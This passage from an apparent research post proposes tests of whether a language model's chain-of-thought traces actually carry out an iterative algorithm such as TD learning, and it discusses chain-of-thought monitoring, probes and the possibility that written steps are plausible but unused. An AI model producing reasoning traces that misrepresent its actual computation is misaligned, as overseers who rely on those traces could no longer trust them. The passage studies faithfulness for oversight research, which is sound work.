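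These are good reasons not to assume that a trace means what it appears to mean. But traces can still be informative, as METR's detector shows, and the shuffled traces show only that a model can work without meaningful steps, not that every model does.

### When a trace counts as an iterative algorithm

To read a trace as an algorithm such as TD, we need evidence that its steps contain the right values, that the model uses them, and that further steps have the expected effect. The TD construction gives a precise prediction for each:

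| Check | What should happen under TD | What else could look similar |
|---|---|---|
| Decodable state | Each step contains the current estimates | A model solves the problem another way and writes plausible estimates |
| Effect of edits | Changing the newest weights by Δ changes the next ones by (I − αÂ)Δ, and editing older estimates has no effect | Another update rule also reads the latest estimate, but responds by a different amount |
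| More steps | The error shrinks geometrically until the estimates reach the fixed point for the data in the prompt | Filler or repeated attempts raise accuracy without improving an estimate |

Decoding a state from a model's activations requires a control. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) had a model reread its own analyses of computer code and trained probes on its activations to detect which reasoning steps the analyses contained. The probes worked well, but so did classifiers given only the text, so the activations may simply have reflected what the model was reading.

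Li, Ma and colleagues then removed the activation component that one probe used. The model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they removed random components. This is some evidence that the component matters, but the difference is small. Editing a TD estimate is a more precise test, because the formula in the table gives the size of the change.

The number of steps needs a separate test because a model may read its latest estimate correctly but stop at the wrong time. Researchers can cut a chain after k steps and ask for the values, which should match w_k rather than the final answer. They can also let the chain continue and check that the estimates settle. Replacing the estimates with dots should remove most of the benefit of writing them out.

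Zhu and colleagues' models pass the first two checks on most steps of the grid task, where the written values are readable and edits have the predicted effect. The size of the grid fixes the number of steps, so the task can't test how the model responds to more steps. Policy evaluation would allow all three checks on the same chain. The two-state example would be too easy, though, since a current model may well solve it in a single pass. A fair test would need more states and a discount factor close to 1, so that writing down its estimates helps the model.
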